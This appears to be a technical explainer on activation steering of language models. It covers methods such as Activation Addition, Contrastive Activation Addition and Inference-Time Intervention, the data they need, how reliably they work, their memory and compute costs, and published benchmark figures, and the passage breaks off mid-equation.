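# Activation steering of language models: what it costs, what data it needs and what it damages

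## What is activation steering, and what should a good method achieve?

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The weights, which are the values set by training, do not change. Someone who wants a model to sound kinder or stop producing insults can add a small correction to its activations during generation and remove it at any time. Researchers also call it activation engineering or representation engineering.

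The main appeal of activation steering is that it needs few resources. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), it usually takes less data than conventional fine-tuning, changes no parameters and takes little compute to apply. Its usual drawback is that a correction strong enough to change the topic or tone can also make the model repeat itself or fail to follow the request. Steering also requires access to internal activations, which commercial interfaces normally hide, so researchers have mostly tested it on open models, often with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

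### Activations and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that vector has 768 entries, and it passes through 12 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector; each computes an update, which the model adds on:

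h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention update) + (feed-forward update)

Here h_ℓ is the activation of one token after layer ℓ. The running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer takes the total so far as input and adds its result to it. Later work usually credits this view of the transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). The model selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

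Steering is simple to carry out because each layer adds its output to a running sum. A vector added at a middle layer stays in that sum and reaches every later layer, unless one of those layers adds something that cancels it.

### The basic edit

In its plainest form, steering is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

The symbol h stands for the activation of a token at a chosen layer, and v for the steering vector, which has the same number of entries as h. The steering strength α is a single number that scales v. The next layer receives the edited activation h′ = h + αv in place of h. Setting α to zero gives back the original model, a larger α steers more strongly, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, uses both signs to raise or lower a behaviour, and adds the vector at every token position after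 the user's prompt. Some methods also multiply each entry of h by its own factor before adding the vector, which doubles how many numbers must be stored.

The usual explanation for why steering works is that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space, so moving the activations along one of these directions makes the concept more or less present in the model's output. Researchers have reported such directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, among others, but training does not guarantee a clean direction for every behaviour.

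### From Plug and Play to Activation Addition

An early antecedent did not use a fixed vector. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attached a small attribute model to a GPT-2 of 345 million parameters. The attribute model was either a list of topic words or a one-layer sentiment classifier, and it scored how far a text had the wanted property a. Before choosing each token, the program ran the language model forward and worked out which change to its stored activations H would raise that score. It then shifted them:

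ΔH ← ΔH + η ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

where η is the step size (the published rule also normalises the gradient). It took 3 to 10 such steps per token and then drew the token from the altered probabilities. Left unchecked, this drove the text into improbable nonsense, so Dathathri and colleagues added a penalty for straying from the unmodified model's predictions and blended the two sets of probabilities. The method had a strength knob, and it already needed a guard for fluency. It also needed a backward pass through the model at every token, which makes generation expensive.

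In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for the steering vector before generation instead of during it. They kept the weights of the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 fixed, started from a random vector, and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made the model produce one particular sentence. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 of 12 recovered their sentences with scores above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Vectors added at the embedding layer scored 34, and those added just before the output scored 7.

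A vector that reproduces one sentence has limited use, but averages of such vectors can capture style. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, subtracted one group's mean vector from the other's, and added a scaled copy of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. This often flipped the sentiment, but repetition became common at higher scaling factors. One input praising a dish became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", although the next higher factor produced a good negative sentence.

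*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner et al., 2023) computes a steering vector without gradient descent. Its method, Activation Addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations at one layer. It then subtracts one set of activations from the other, scales the difference, and adds it to the model's activations while the model processes a different prompt. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer raised the share of outputs about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

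In an early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results on toxicity and sentiment. They withdrew the claim in the later version, where they mainly steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and where the results do not support it. On prompts from the message board /pol/, their method lowered the average toxicity score only from 0.323 to 0.305, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, rose from 19.3 to 48.0. The best competing method lowered toxicity to 0.205, with perplexity slightly below the unsteered model's.

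### The alternatives, and a list of requirements

Prompting is one of several alternatives to steering. The user writes the wanted behaviour into the input, for instance by telling the model that it specialises in some topic. This needs no training or access to the model's internals, but the instruction takes up space in the context window and gives only coarse control over how strongly the model shows the behaviour.

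In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on example answers, adjusting its weights to make similar answers more likely. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, which Turner and colleagues doubt steering can do, but it needs more data and computation.

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. It stores far fewer new numbers than full fine-tuning but still needs gradient-based training.

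Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing a model's answers. The developer trains a reward model to predict those comparisons, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, rank prompting as the cheapest approach, activation steering as medium-cost and fine-tuning as the most expensive. A single ranking hides a good deal, however. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, the Apple paper that introduced a method called LinEAS, break the goal into parts. A good steering method should

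- need few annotated samples,
- be cheap to train, potentially on the user's own device,
- store few parameters,
- add little or no computation at inference, and
- preserve the model's utility, meaning its fluency, knowledge and ability to follow instructions.

The version of the paper published as *LinEAS* sets a stricter data requirement, under which a method should need only a few unpaired samples and no explicit preferences.

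A method can do well on one of these properties and badly on another, because each matters at a different stage. Data collection and training happen once, but storage is needed for as long as a behaviour is kept, and inference takes compute on every token. Plug and Play needs about 1,000 trained parameters for a sentiment classifier and none for a word list, so it takes very little storage, but it uses a lot of compute at inference. Adding a steering vector takes almost no compute, but the vector may still damage the rest of the model.

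### Kinds of supervision

"Few annotated samples" leaves open what the annotation consists of. Supervision here means any outside information about the wanted output, and it comes in several forms, listed roughly from most to least demanding:

- Preference pairs are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. Somebody has to obtain both answers and judge between them.
- Contrastive pairs are two texts matched in content, of which one shows the behaviour and the other does not, such as a factual and a hallucinated reply to one question.
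- Unpaired sets are two collections of text, one with the property and one without, whose members need not correspond.
- Positive-only examples are prompts with answers that show the behaviour, without counterexamples. One way of using target text alone, which *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes, is to average the activations on it and subtract the mean over all training activations, so that nobody has to define an opposite.
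- A written description states the behaviour in words, as a prompt does.
- With no supervision at all, a method has only the model itself to work from, and a person finds out afterwards what a given direction does.

The kind of data a method uses is separate from how much it needs. Activation Addition uses contrastive pairs but can work from a single pair. Subramani and colleagues needed 100 labelled sentences per class, though with 10 per class their method was still competitive with some older baselines. They call their sentiment transfer unsupervised because no sentence was paired with a rewritten version. The sentences were sorted by sentiment, so in the terms above the method used unpaired sets.

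The ordering is only rough, because which data are easy to collect depends on the task. To make models less toxic, Macocco and colleagues gave the steering methods unpaired texts, 356 toxic and 379 harmless. Fine-tuning used only positive examples, but random harmless sentences would not have taught the model to continue toxic prompts harmlessly. It needed 455 examples of a highly toxic prompt followed by a harmless continuation.

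A reward signal can replace examples. Plug and Play uses the score from its attribute model, and Rodríguez and colleagues trained a LoRA baseline by reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier as the reward. This approach often still depends on human labelling, because classifiers are normally trained on texts that people have labelled, although a hand-written word list needs no labelled texts.

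### How researchers measure success and damage

The most direct way to measure the effect of steering on open-ended text is to have a second language model rate the text. Macocco and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter judge model score each continuation 0, 1 or 2 for the presence (or absence) of the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The AxBench benchmark takes the harmonic mean of three such ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

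Judge models make mistakes. Macocco and colleagues compared their judge's scores with their own blind ratings of 1,200 continuations. Agreement was 0.78 for the presence of a concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction following, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judge often scored instruction following too high. In 176 cases, it gave full marks to a continuation that a human rater had found only weakly connected to the prompt.

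Researchers usually measure toxicity by running a classifier over the outputs and calculating the share it flags. Gibberish is rarely toxic, so the classifier does not distinguish it from a polite answer, and the result means little without a check on utility.

Perplexity is the commonest check. For a text of T tokens it is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t) ),

which is low when a model finds each token x_t predictable from the tokens before it. Two different measurements go by this name. Rodríguez and colleagues compute the steered model's perplexity on a fixed set of 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, which tests whether the model still predicts ordinary text. Macocco and colleagues use a separate model to score what the steered model wrote. They found this an unreliable guide to fluency: endless repetition is easy to predict and therefore scores well, while fluent prose in an unusual style can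 score badly. The simple ratio of distinct words to total words tracked fluency more closely.

Researchers use MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check a steered model's general ability. A model can keep choosing correct options while its free-form text gets worse, so the multiple-choice format can miss this damage. Macocco and colleagues also object that recognizing facts has little to do with typical steering goals such as style or persona.

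These measures show that the requirements can conflict. Rodríguez and colleagues applied several methods to DeepSeek-7B, an open model of about 7 billion parameters, using 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, and then had the model continue 1,000 prompts. The table gives their results for prompting, Contrastive Activation Addition (Rimsky and colleagues' method), Inference-Time Intervention (which takes its vectors from a linear classifier), and the LoRA baseline with its classifier reward.

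| Method | Stored numbers | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 4.30% | 8.49 | 48.3% |
| Prompting | – | 4.20% | 8.51 | 48.2% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, middle layer | 4,300 | 4.72% | 8.73 | 44.8% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, all layers | 130,000 | 0.07% | over 1,000 | 23.1% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 130,000 | 2.83% | 7.71 | 48.5% |
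| LoRA with classifier reward | 1,970,000 | 1.97% | 8.67 | 47.8% |

Applying Contrastive Activation Addition to every layer almost eliminated toxicity but severely damaged the model's general ability, as measured by MMLU, a four-option test on which guessing scores 25%. Rodríguez and colleagues dismiss the toxicity figure as invalid. Applying the method only to the middle layer did much less damage but did not reduce toxicity. LoRA cut toxicity by more than half with little loss of utility, but training took 99 minutes, compared with 4 seconds for Inference-Time Intervention. LoRA's training reward also came from the same classifier that was later used to evaluate it.

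The comparison is not quite fair to Contrastive Activation Addition. Rodríguez and colleagues ran it at a default strength of 1, but searched for a good strength for Inference-Time Intervention and settled on 0.5. A lower strength might have done less damage, so the collapse in the table, which comes from one setting on one model, is a poor basis for judging the method as a whole.

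## How is a steering vector computed from contrasting examples?

To compute most steering vectors, a researcher runs the model on text that shows the target behaviour and on text that does not, records the activations at some layer, and subtracts one set from the other. Whether the vector works depends mostly on which texts the researcher chose and on the token at which they recorded the activations.

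### One pair: Activation Addition

Activation Addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, takes the activations of two short prompts at one layer and subtracts one set from the other, as in "Love" minus "Hate". It subtracts position by position, so the researcher first pads the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens. The result is one vector per token position. The method scales these vectors by α and adds them, at the same layer, to the activations of the first few tokens of the user's prompt. The edit reaches later tokens through attention.

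One pair of examples is quick to write, but "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. They are also different words that occur in different phrases, and subtracting the activations for one from those for the other keeps all of these differences.

### Many pairs: Contrastive Activation Addition

Contrastive Activation Addition averages over hundreds of pairs, so that the accidents of any one pair count for less. Rimsky and colleagues mostly built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. A question about short-sighted choices, for instance, offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The positive text is the question followed by "(B", and the negative text is the same question followed by "(A". The two texts differ only in the final letter, and the method records the activation at that letter. With N questions, the vector for layer ℓ is

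v = (1/N) Σ [ h_ℓ(question i, matching answer) − h_ℓ(question i, other answer) ]

During generation, the method adds αv to the output of layer ℓ at every token after the user's prompt. Layers near the middle of the network usually work best. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) used layer 13 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where each vector has 4,096 entries.

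*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's longer thesis on the same experiments, tests how many pairs are enough. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from smaller random subsets. He used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most behaviours, 100 pairs gave a similarity above 0.9, and 150 pairs gave one above 0.95. These figures are somewhat inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. They also measure only whether the vector has stabilised, and a stable vector can still steer badly.

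### A classifier on attention heads: Inference-Time Intervention

Inference-Time Intervention, which Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful, edits a smaller part of the network, the outputs of individual attention heads. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each produces a short vector. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 heads per layer, and each head's vector has 128 numbers.

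The method runs the model on questions followed by true or false answers and records each attention head's output at the last token. For each head, it trains a linear classifier to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then selects the heads whose classifiers are most accurate on held-out examples and shifts their outputs at each new token during generation. The direction of the shift can be the classifier's weight vector or the difference between the head's mean outputs for true and false answers.

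Contrastive Activation Addition edits the residual stream directly, so it needs no search over heads. The search used in Inference-Time Intervention seems to make little difference to accuracy on reasoning and maths questions. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on five such tests, with between 2 and 64 heads for Inference-Time Intervention. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, average accuracy rose from 56.0% without steering to 59.0% with Inference-Time Intervention and 58.5% with Contrastive Activation Addition. The two methods were also within half a percentage point of each other on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

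### What the pairing is for

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose two positive examples have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 2), and two negative examples have (1, 1) and (2, 3). The positive mean is (4, 1.5) and the negative mean is (1.5, 2), so the difference of means is

v = (4, 1.5) − (1.5, 2) = (2.5, −0.5)

Steering a new activation h = (2, 2) with α = 0.5 gives

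h′ = (2, 2) + 0.5 × (2.5, −0.5) = (3.25, 1.75)

Contrastive Activation Addition subtracts within pairs first and averages afterwards. Here the paired differences are (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0) and (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1), and their average is again (2.5, −0.5). If the negatives swap partners, the differences become (1, −2) and (4, 1), which also average to (2.5, −0.5). The general rule is

(1/N) Σ (p_i − n_i) = (1/N) Σ p_i − (1/N) Σ n_i

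where p_i and n_i are the positive and negative activations of pair i. A researcher could shuffle the partners at random and still get the same vector.

Matching the texts in each pair helps keep unrelated differences out of v. Suppose the first number in the example tracks kindness and the second tracks the length of the answer. The positives average 1.5 on length and the negatives average 2, so v has a length entry of −0.5, and steering towards kindness would also push the model towards shorter answers. If each positive text had matched its partner in length, that entry would have been zero.

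Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of examples share, so any difference in topic or format between them also ends up in the vector. Large random samples from a single source would balance these features on average, which is one reason unmatched collections can work. Matched pairs achieve that balance with fewer texts, and a language model can write them.

Subtracting the activations of a multiple-choice pair cancels almost everything except the difference in answer letter. If "B" were the answer that matched the target behavior in every question, the vector would partly encode a preference for the letter B. Balancing the letters across questions removes this bias from the training data, but the model may still prefer one letter over another when it answers.

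Some methods depend on which texts are paired. Feng and colleagues, for example, count how often each activation entry is higher for the positive text than for its partner, and that count can change when the pairs change.

### Which token to record

Contrastive Activation Addition records the activation after the answer has appeared. It could instead record the activation just before the answer begins, once the model has read the instruction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this choice matters in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

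The experiment had 20 steering targets, including mentioning cats, answering with many emoji, refusing, and giving readable nonsense. The source text was an instruction with a question, an answer showing the target behaviour, or both together. The activation taken from each text was either the last token's or the average over all tokens. A judge model counted an output as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. The table gives success rates averaged over four or five ways of turning the activations into a vector.

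| Source text | Activation recorded | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 33.6% | 50.6% | 58.6% | 47.6% |
| Prompt only | Average | 16.4% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 6.0% | 21.0% | 47.3% | 24.8% |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 23.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | Last token | 7.8% | 24.1% | 33.0% | 21.6% |
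| Answer only | Average | 11.9% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 19.8% |

Steering vectors computed only from answers that plainly showed the behaviour worked worst. Those computed from activations at the last token of the prompt worked best on average, though on Qwen averaging over the prompt and answer worked slightly better. Ye and colleagues conclude that a vector is much more useful when it captures what the model is about to do than when it captures what the model has already written.

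Averaging over prompt and answer may give good results because some of the averaged activations contain the same preparatory signal. Halfway through an emoji-heavy answer, for example, the model is about to write more emoji. Ye and colleagues tested this explanation by estimating a direction from activations just before the behaviour and removing it from the prompt-and-answer vectors. Success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% on Gemma, from 52.7% to 33.4% on Qwen and from 23.1% to 14.9% on Llama.

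The experiments also included tasks in which the model's preparation for the answer ends once the answer appears, such as giving the antonym of a word. Vectors recorded just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that already contained it.

The same work shows why matching the examples helps. To steer towards dogs, Ye and colleagues gave the model an instruction and some examples about dogs, then a new question with an answer that stopped just before the word "dog". They recorded the last activation and subtracted the one for the same question and unfinished answer without the earlier material about dogs. Because both texts ended identically, the subtraction removed the effects of the question, the chat format and the unfinished answer.

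With simple averaging, this raised success on Gemma to 86.3%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary negative examples and 28.8% for positive examples alone. The corresponding figures were 54.6%, 34.8% and 16.8% on Llama, and 72.5%, 58.4% and 40.6% on Qwen. A well-matched contrast helped a great deal in these tests, but steering does not strictly require contrasting examples. Positive examples alone had some effect, and unsupervised methods use no labelled examples.

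The success rates are best cases because Ye and colleagues searched over layers and strengths for each source and reported the highest score. In a separate check, they chose these settings on one set of questions and tested on another, and the last token of the prompt still beat averages over answers alone.

The results of Braun and colleagues are harder to reconcile with an advantage for reading activations just before the behaviour. They compared seven ways of building the training texts, with activations recorded at the last token before the answer in some and at the answer letter in others. None was clearly better across the 36 behaviours. The vectors were often different, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they steered about equally well on average. Braun and colleagues used one layer and mostly one strength, and they measured the model's preference between two answer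 options. Ye and colleagues tuned both the layer and the strength, and they judged free text. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Reading just before the behaviour looks like the better default for open-ended generation, but its advantage may not carry over to multiple-choice tests.

### Which examples to use

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own fine-tuning data are an ideal source of contrasting examples, since those data helped to shape its behaviour. They used Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. They built vectors for refusing or complying with requests from seven safety datasets, three of which were used to train Tülu, with 128 examples on each side of the contrast. Their score is the share of test prompts on which a vector produced the target response at one or more steering strengths, averaged over steering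 towards refusal and away from it.

Vectors from Tülu's own training data scored between 0.924 and 0.990, and vectors from the four outside datasets scored between 0.730 and 0.977. The averages differ by about 0.07. Bodin and colleagues then repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have been trained on any of the seven datasets. The gap grew to 0.09, although it should have shrunk if Tülu's training on the data had caused it.

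More likely, Tülu's developers had picked good datasets. They left some examples from one of these, CoCoNot, out of training, and on Tülu those examples scored 0.928, compared with 0.924 for the included ones. Much of the gap also comes from a single weak outside dataset, Do-Not-Answer. Without it, the difference on Tülu falls to about 0.01. The choice of dataset still matters, since the same subtraction gave scores from 0.667 to 0.960 on Llama.

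Developers often keep their fine-tuning data private, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model had trained on, using scores such as the probability the model assigns to a response. On Tülu, vectors from the 128 top-ranked examples per side scored between 0.974 and 0.979, barely above the 0.966 average for random draws. On Llama, vectors from the top-ranked examples scored between 0.489 and 0.885, below the random average of 0.943, so picking examples at random was safer.

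Another approach keeps every example but gives some of them more weight. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, argue that a plain average mixes strong examples of a concept with weak ones. They score each example with an influence function, which estimates how the model would change if that example had counted slightly more in training. To define the concept, they write prompts with two endings, such as a view from a window that continues with a giraffe or with a cloud. An example scores highly if giving it more weight would make the concept's endings more probable relative to the others. The scores then become weights:

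w_i = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k / τ)

Here s_i is the standardised score of example i at a given layer, and τ sets how uneven the weights are. A very large τ gives equal weights, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the top example. In the two-number example above, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the two positives would move their mean from (4, 1.5) to (4.5, 1.75) and change v to (3, −0.25). Dixon and colleagues applied the weights to two methods based on transport maps, which shift and rescale each activation entry separately. They did not test the weights on a difference of means.

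Weighting helped most with toxicity. On Gemma-2-2B, a judge model classified 34.4% of continuations as toxic without steering, 9.5% with LinEAS and 1.8% with weighted LinEAS. On Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 26.8%, 10.1% and 5.2%. Weighting did not change MMLU accuracy, which was 52.0% on Gemma and 55.4% on Llama.

The results were worse when the goal was to make the model mention everyday objects such as balloons or churches. On Gemma, adding weights to Act, a simpler transport method, raised the concept's presence only from 70.8% to 72.1%. MMLU accuracy fell from 46.6% to 26.7%, close to guessing. On Llama, the same change cut the concept's presence from 25.1% to 2.9%. Weighted LinEAS raised it on Llama from 28.7% to 42.0%, but lowered MMLU accuracy by almost nine points.

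Dixon and colleagues had expected less benefit for objects than for toxicity, because a few words are enough to identify an object, while toxic texts include threats, slurs and others that share little vocabulary. The experiments do not show whether the gain depends on influence functions. A score based only on activations, which takes less compute, ranked the examples quite differently, but the experiments compared only the rankings, not how well the resulting vectors steer.

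Adding more contrastive pairs made little difference for the unweighted methods. Dixon and colleagues increased the number from 32 to 1,024 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models prefer true answers to common falsehoods. The probability that the model assigned to true answers changed by at most half a percentage point.

### Why some behaviours give unreliable vectors

Careful pairing does not guarantee a vector that works on every input. According to Braun's thesis, Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) and found many inputs on which the vector pushed the model the wrong way. This was partly because the models preferred particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even with balanced training data. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model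 tended to be hard to steer in the other. Vectors had less effect when the system or user instructions changed, and they carried over best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering.

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the training activations. They took the same 36 behaviours, computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 new questions. For each question they measured

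m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before softmax. If steering lowers m, it has made the wanted answer less likely relative to the alternative. This happened on about a third of all questions, and on between 3% and 50% for individual behaviours. The measure is stricter than counting changed answers, because m can fall while the model still picks the same option.

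Disagreement among the pairs was the best warning sign that steering would be weak or backfire. Each pair has its own difference vector, and v is the average of these vectors. Braun and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each difference and v, and found that behaviours with higher similarity had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. In the worked example, the differences (2, 0) and (3, −1) have similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 with v. If the examples swap partners, the differences become (1, −2) and (4, 1) and the similarities fall to 0.61 and 0.90, although v is the same. Agreement therefore depends on how the examples are paired, so it is a meaningful check only when the pairs match in content.

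The vector is also shorter when the differences vary in direction, because opposing differences cancel. In the thesis, a typical difference was about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. A larger α can compensate for the shorter vector, but a single direction still fits the individual pairs poorly.

Overlap between the two groups is another warning sign. Braun and colleagues projected all activations onto the line through the two means and computed

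d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

which is large when the positive and negative groups sit far apart relative to their spread. Behaviours with a high d′ were easier to steer. When the groups overlap, one fixed shift moves some activations too far and others not far enough.

Classifiers can find directions that separate the groups better than the difference of means does. In Braun's thesis, even the less steerable behaviours had little or no overlap along directions found by logistic regression or by linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for each group's spread. This is weak evidence that those behaviours have a better direction, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and then measured separation on the same activations. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups.

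Rewriting the training texts did not solve the problem either. Adding instructions or worked examples made the pairs agree more closely, and for the texts that stopped before the answer, 10 pairs were often enough for a stable vector. But behaviours that steered badly with one kind of text usually steered badly with the others. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that a single direction cannot capture some behaviours. They tested one 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, so it is still unclear how well the two warning signs predict failures in free text. Checking for both signs takes little extra computation because it uses only the activations already recorded to compute the vector.

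## What does steering cost in memory and computation?

A plain steering vector takes up a few kilobytes and adds almost no arithmetic. Newer methods often replace it with something larger or compute a new vector for each request, and they need memory and computation at different times. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) distinguish between one-off preparation of the method, setup for each new behaviour, and extra work for every generated token.

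### Preparation, setup and work per token

The table divides the costs of five approaches this way. HyperSteer uses a large trained network to turn a written description of a behaviour into a vector. FLAS, by Jin and colleagues, uses a smaller network to move each token's activation in three steps. ReFT-r1 uses gradient descent to train a small edit for each behaviour.

| Method | One-off preparation | Setup for each behaviour | Work per generated token |
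|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | Writing a prompt | Attention to the prompt's tokens |
| Difference of means | None | Running the model on contrasting examples | One vector addition |
| ReFT-r1 | None | Gradient training | A small low-rank calculation |
| HyperSteer | Training a network of 2.6 billion parameters | One pass through that network | One vector addition |
| FLAS | Training a network of 98 million parameters | Encoding the description with two layers | Three passes through the network |

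The most efficient method depends on how many behaviours a developer needs. For one or two, few methods are more efficient than a difference of means. If users can type in any behaviour, collecting examples for each is impractical, and training HyperSteer or FLAS once can be worthwhile. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS for up to 80,000 steps on roughly 16,000 concepts. After that training, FLAS needs only a description of a new concept.

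ReFT-r1 takes about 666 trillion operations per behaviour. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, a model with 2.6 billion parameters uses that many operations to process about 130,000 tokens. That is little computation for one behaviour, but 16,000 behaviours would take as much as processing about 2 billion tokens.

Prompting also requires setup work that latency figures don't include. In the AxBench comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes a separate steering prompt for each concept.

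Computing a plain vector needs no more memory than using the model. Feng and colleagues say this about their method, which runs the model forward once over a small set of contrasting examples. Gradient training needs more memory because it must store intermediate results for the backward pass.

Searching for a good layer and strength can take longer than computing the edit. Jin and colleagues fitted one baseline, Linear-AcT, on 72 examples of each kind. They then tried 11 strengths on five development prompts, generating 55 answers per concept. At 34 milliseconds per token, 55 answers of 128 tokens would take about four minutes without batching.

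The search takes even more work when each test is a physical task. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steer robot-control models by multiplying their activations by a matrix. A full search covered 120 to 240 combinations of settings per task, and testing each one meant running the robot, usually in simulation. The researchers could choose the layer and narrow one other setting from the recorded activations alone, which left only 3% to 8% of the combinations to test. The combination they chose this way had 92% to 93% of the best combination's success rate.

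### How much memory a vector takes up

Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, has activations of 2,304 numbers and 26 layers. With 2 bytes per number, a steering vector takes up

2,304 × 2 bytes = 4,608 bytes, or about 4.6 KB, for one layer

4,608 bytes × 26 = 119,808 bytes, or about 120 KB, for all layers

The model has 2.6 billion weights, which take up 5.2 GB. That is more than 40,000 times the size of the larger vector.

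For someone choosing between steering and a written instruction, the KV cache is a more useful comparison. When a model processes a prompt, it stores two sets of numbers for each token at every layer, called keys and values, so that later tokens can refer back to them without recomputing them. In its published configuration, Gemma-2-2B has four key-value heads per layer, each with 256 numbers. One prompt token therefore takes up

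2 × 4 × 256 × 26 × 2 bytes = 106,496 bytes, or about 106 KB

Steering vectors for all 26 layers need about as much memory as one extra word in the prompt. A 200-token instruction needs 21 MB, so 100 simultaneous conversations with their own copies would need 2.1 GB. If the conversations begin with the same text, servers can cache that text once and avoid most of this memory use. Caching doesn't save memory if each user has a different instruction, and every new token still has to attend to the 200 cached tokens.

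Other steering methods store much more than a vector. COAST uses a conceptor, a square matrix with one row and one column for each entry in the activation. The table gives sizes for Gemma-2-2B at 2 bytes per number.

| Stored item | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | 2,304 | 4.6 KB |
| KV cache, one prompt token | 53,248 | 106 KB |
| Steering vector, all layers | 59,904 | 120 KB |
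| Conceptor matrix, one layer | 5.3 million | 10.6 MB |
| KV cache, 200-token instruction | 10.6 million | 21 MB |
| FLAS network | 97.6 million | 195 MB |
| HyperSteer network | 2.62 billion | 5.2 GB |
| Model weights | 2.61 billion | 5.2 GB |

HyperSteer roughly doubles the memory needed for the weights. However, one HyperSteer or FLAS network can steer any number of behaviours, while each vector or matrix steers only one. The FLAS network takes as much space as 42,000 single-layer vectors.

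Some methods need extra memory to decide when to steer. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, wanted LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that reads images and text, to decline questions it cannot answer from the image. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break an activation down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Theirs has 32,768 features for activations of 4,096 numbers. Its two matrices take up

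2 × 32,768 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 512 MiB

and peak GPU memory rose from 14.8 to 15.3 GiB. The steering vector itself has only 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder has to stay in memory because the method reads the features of each question to set the steering strength. With a fixed strength, a developer could compute the vector once and then delete the autoencoder.

### When steering can be free

A developer can sometimes build a constant vector into the model so that it adds no work at all. The feed-forward part of a layer ends by multiplying its input x by a matrix W and, in some models, adding a fixed vector b called a bias. If steering adds αv to the output at every token, then

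(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

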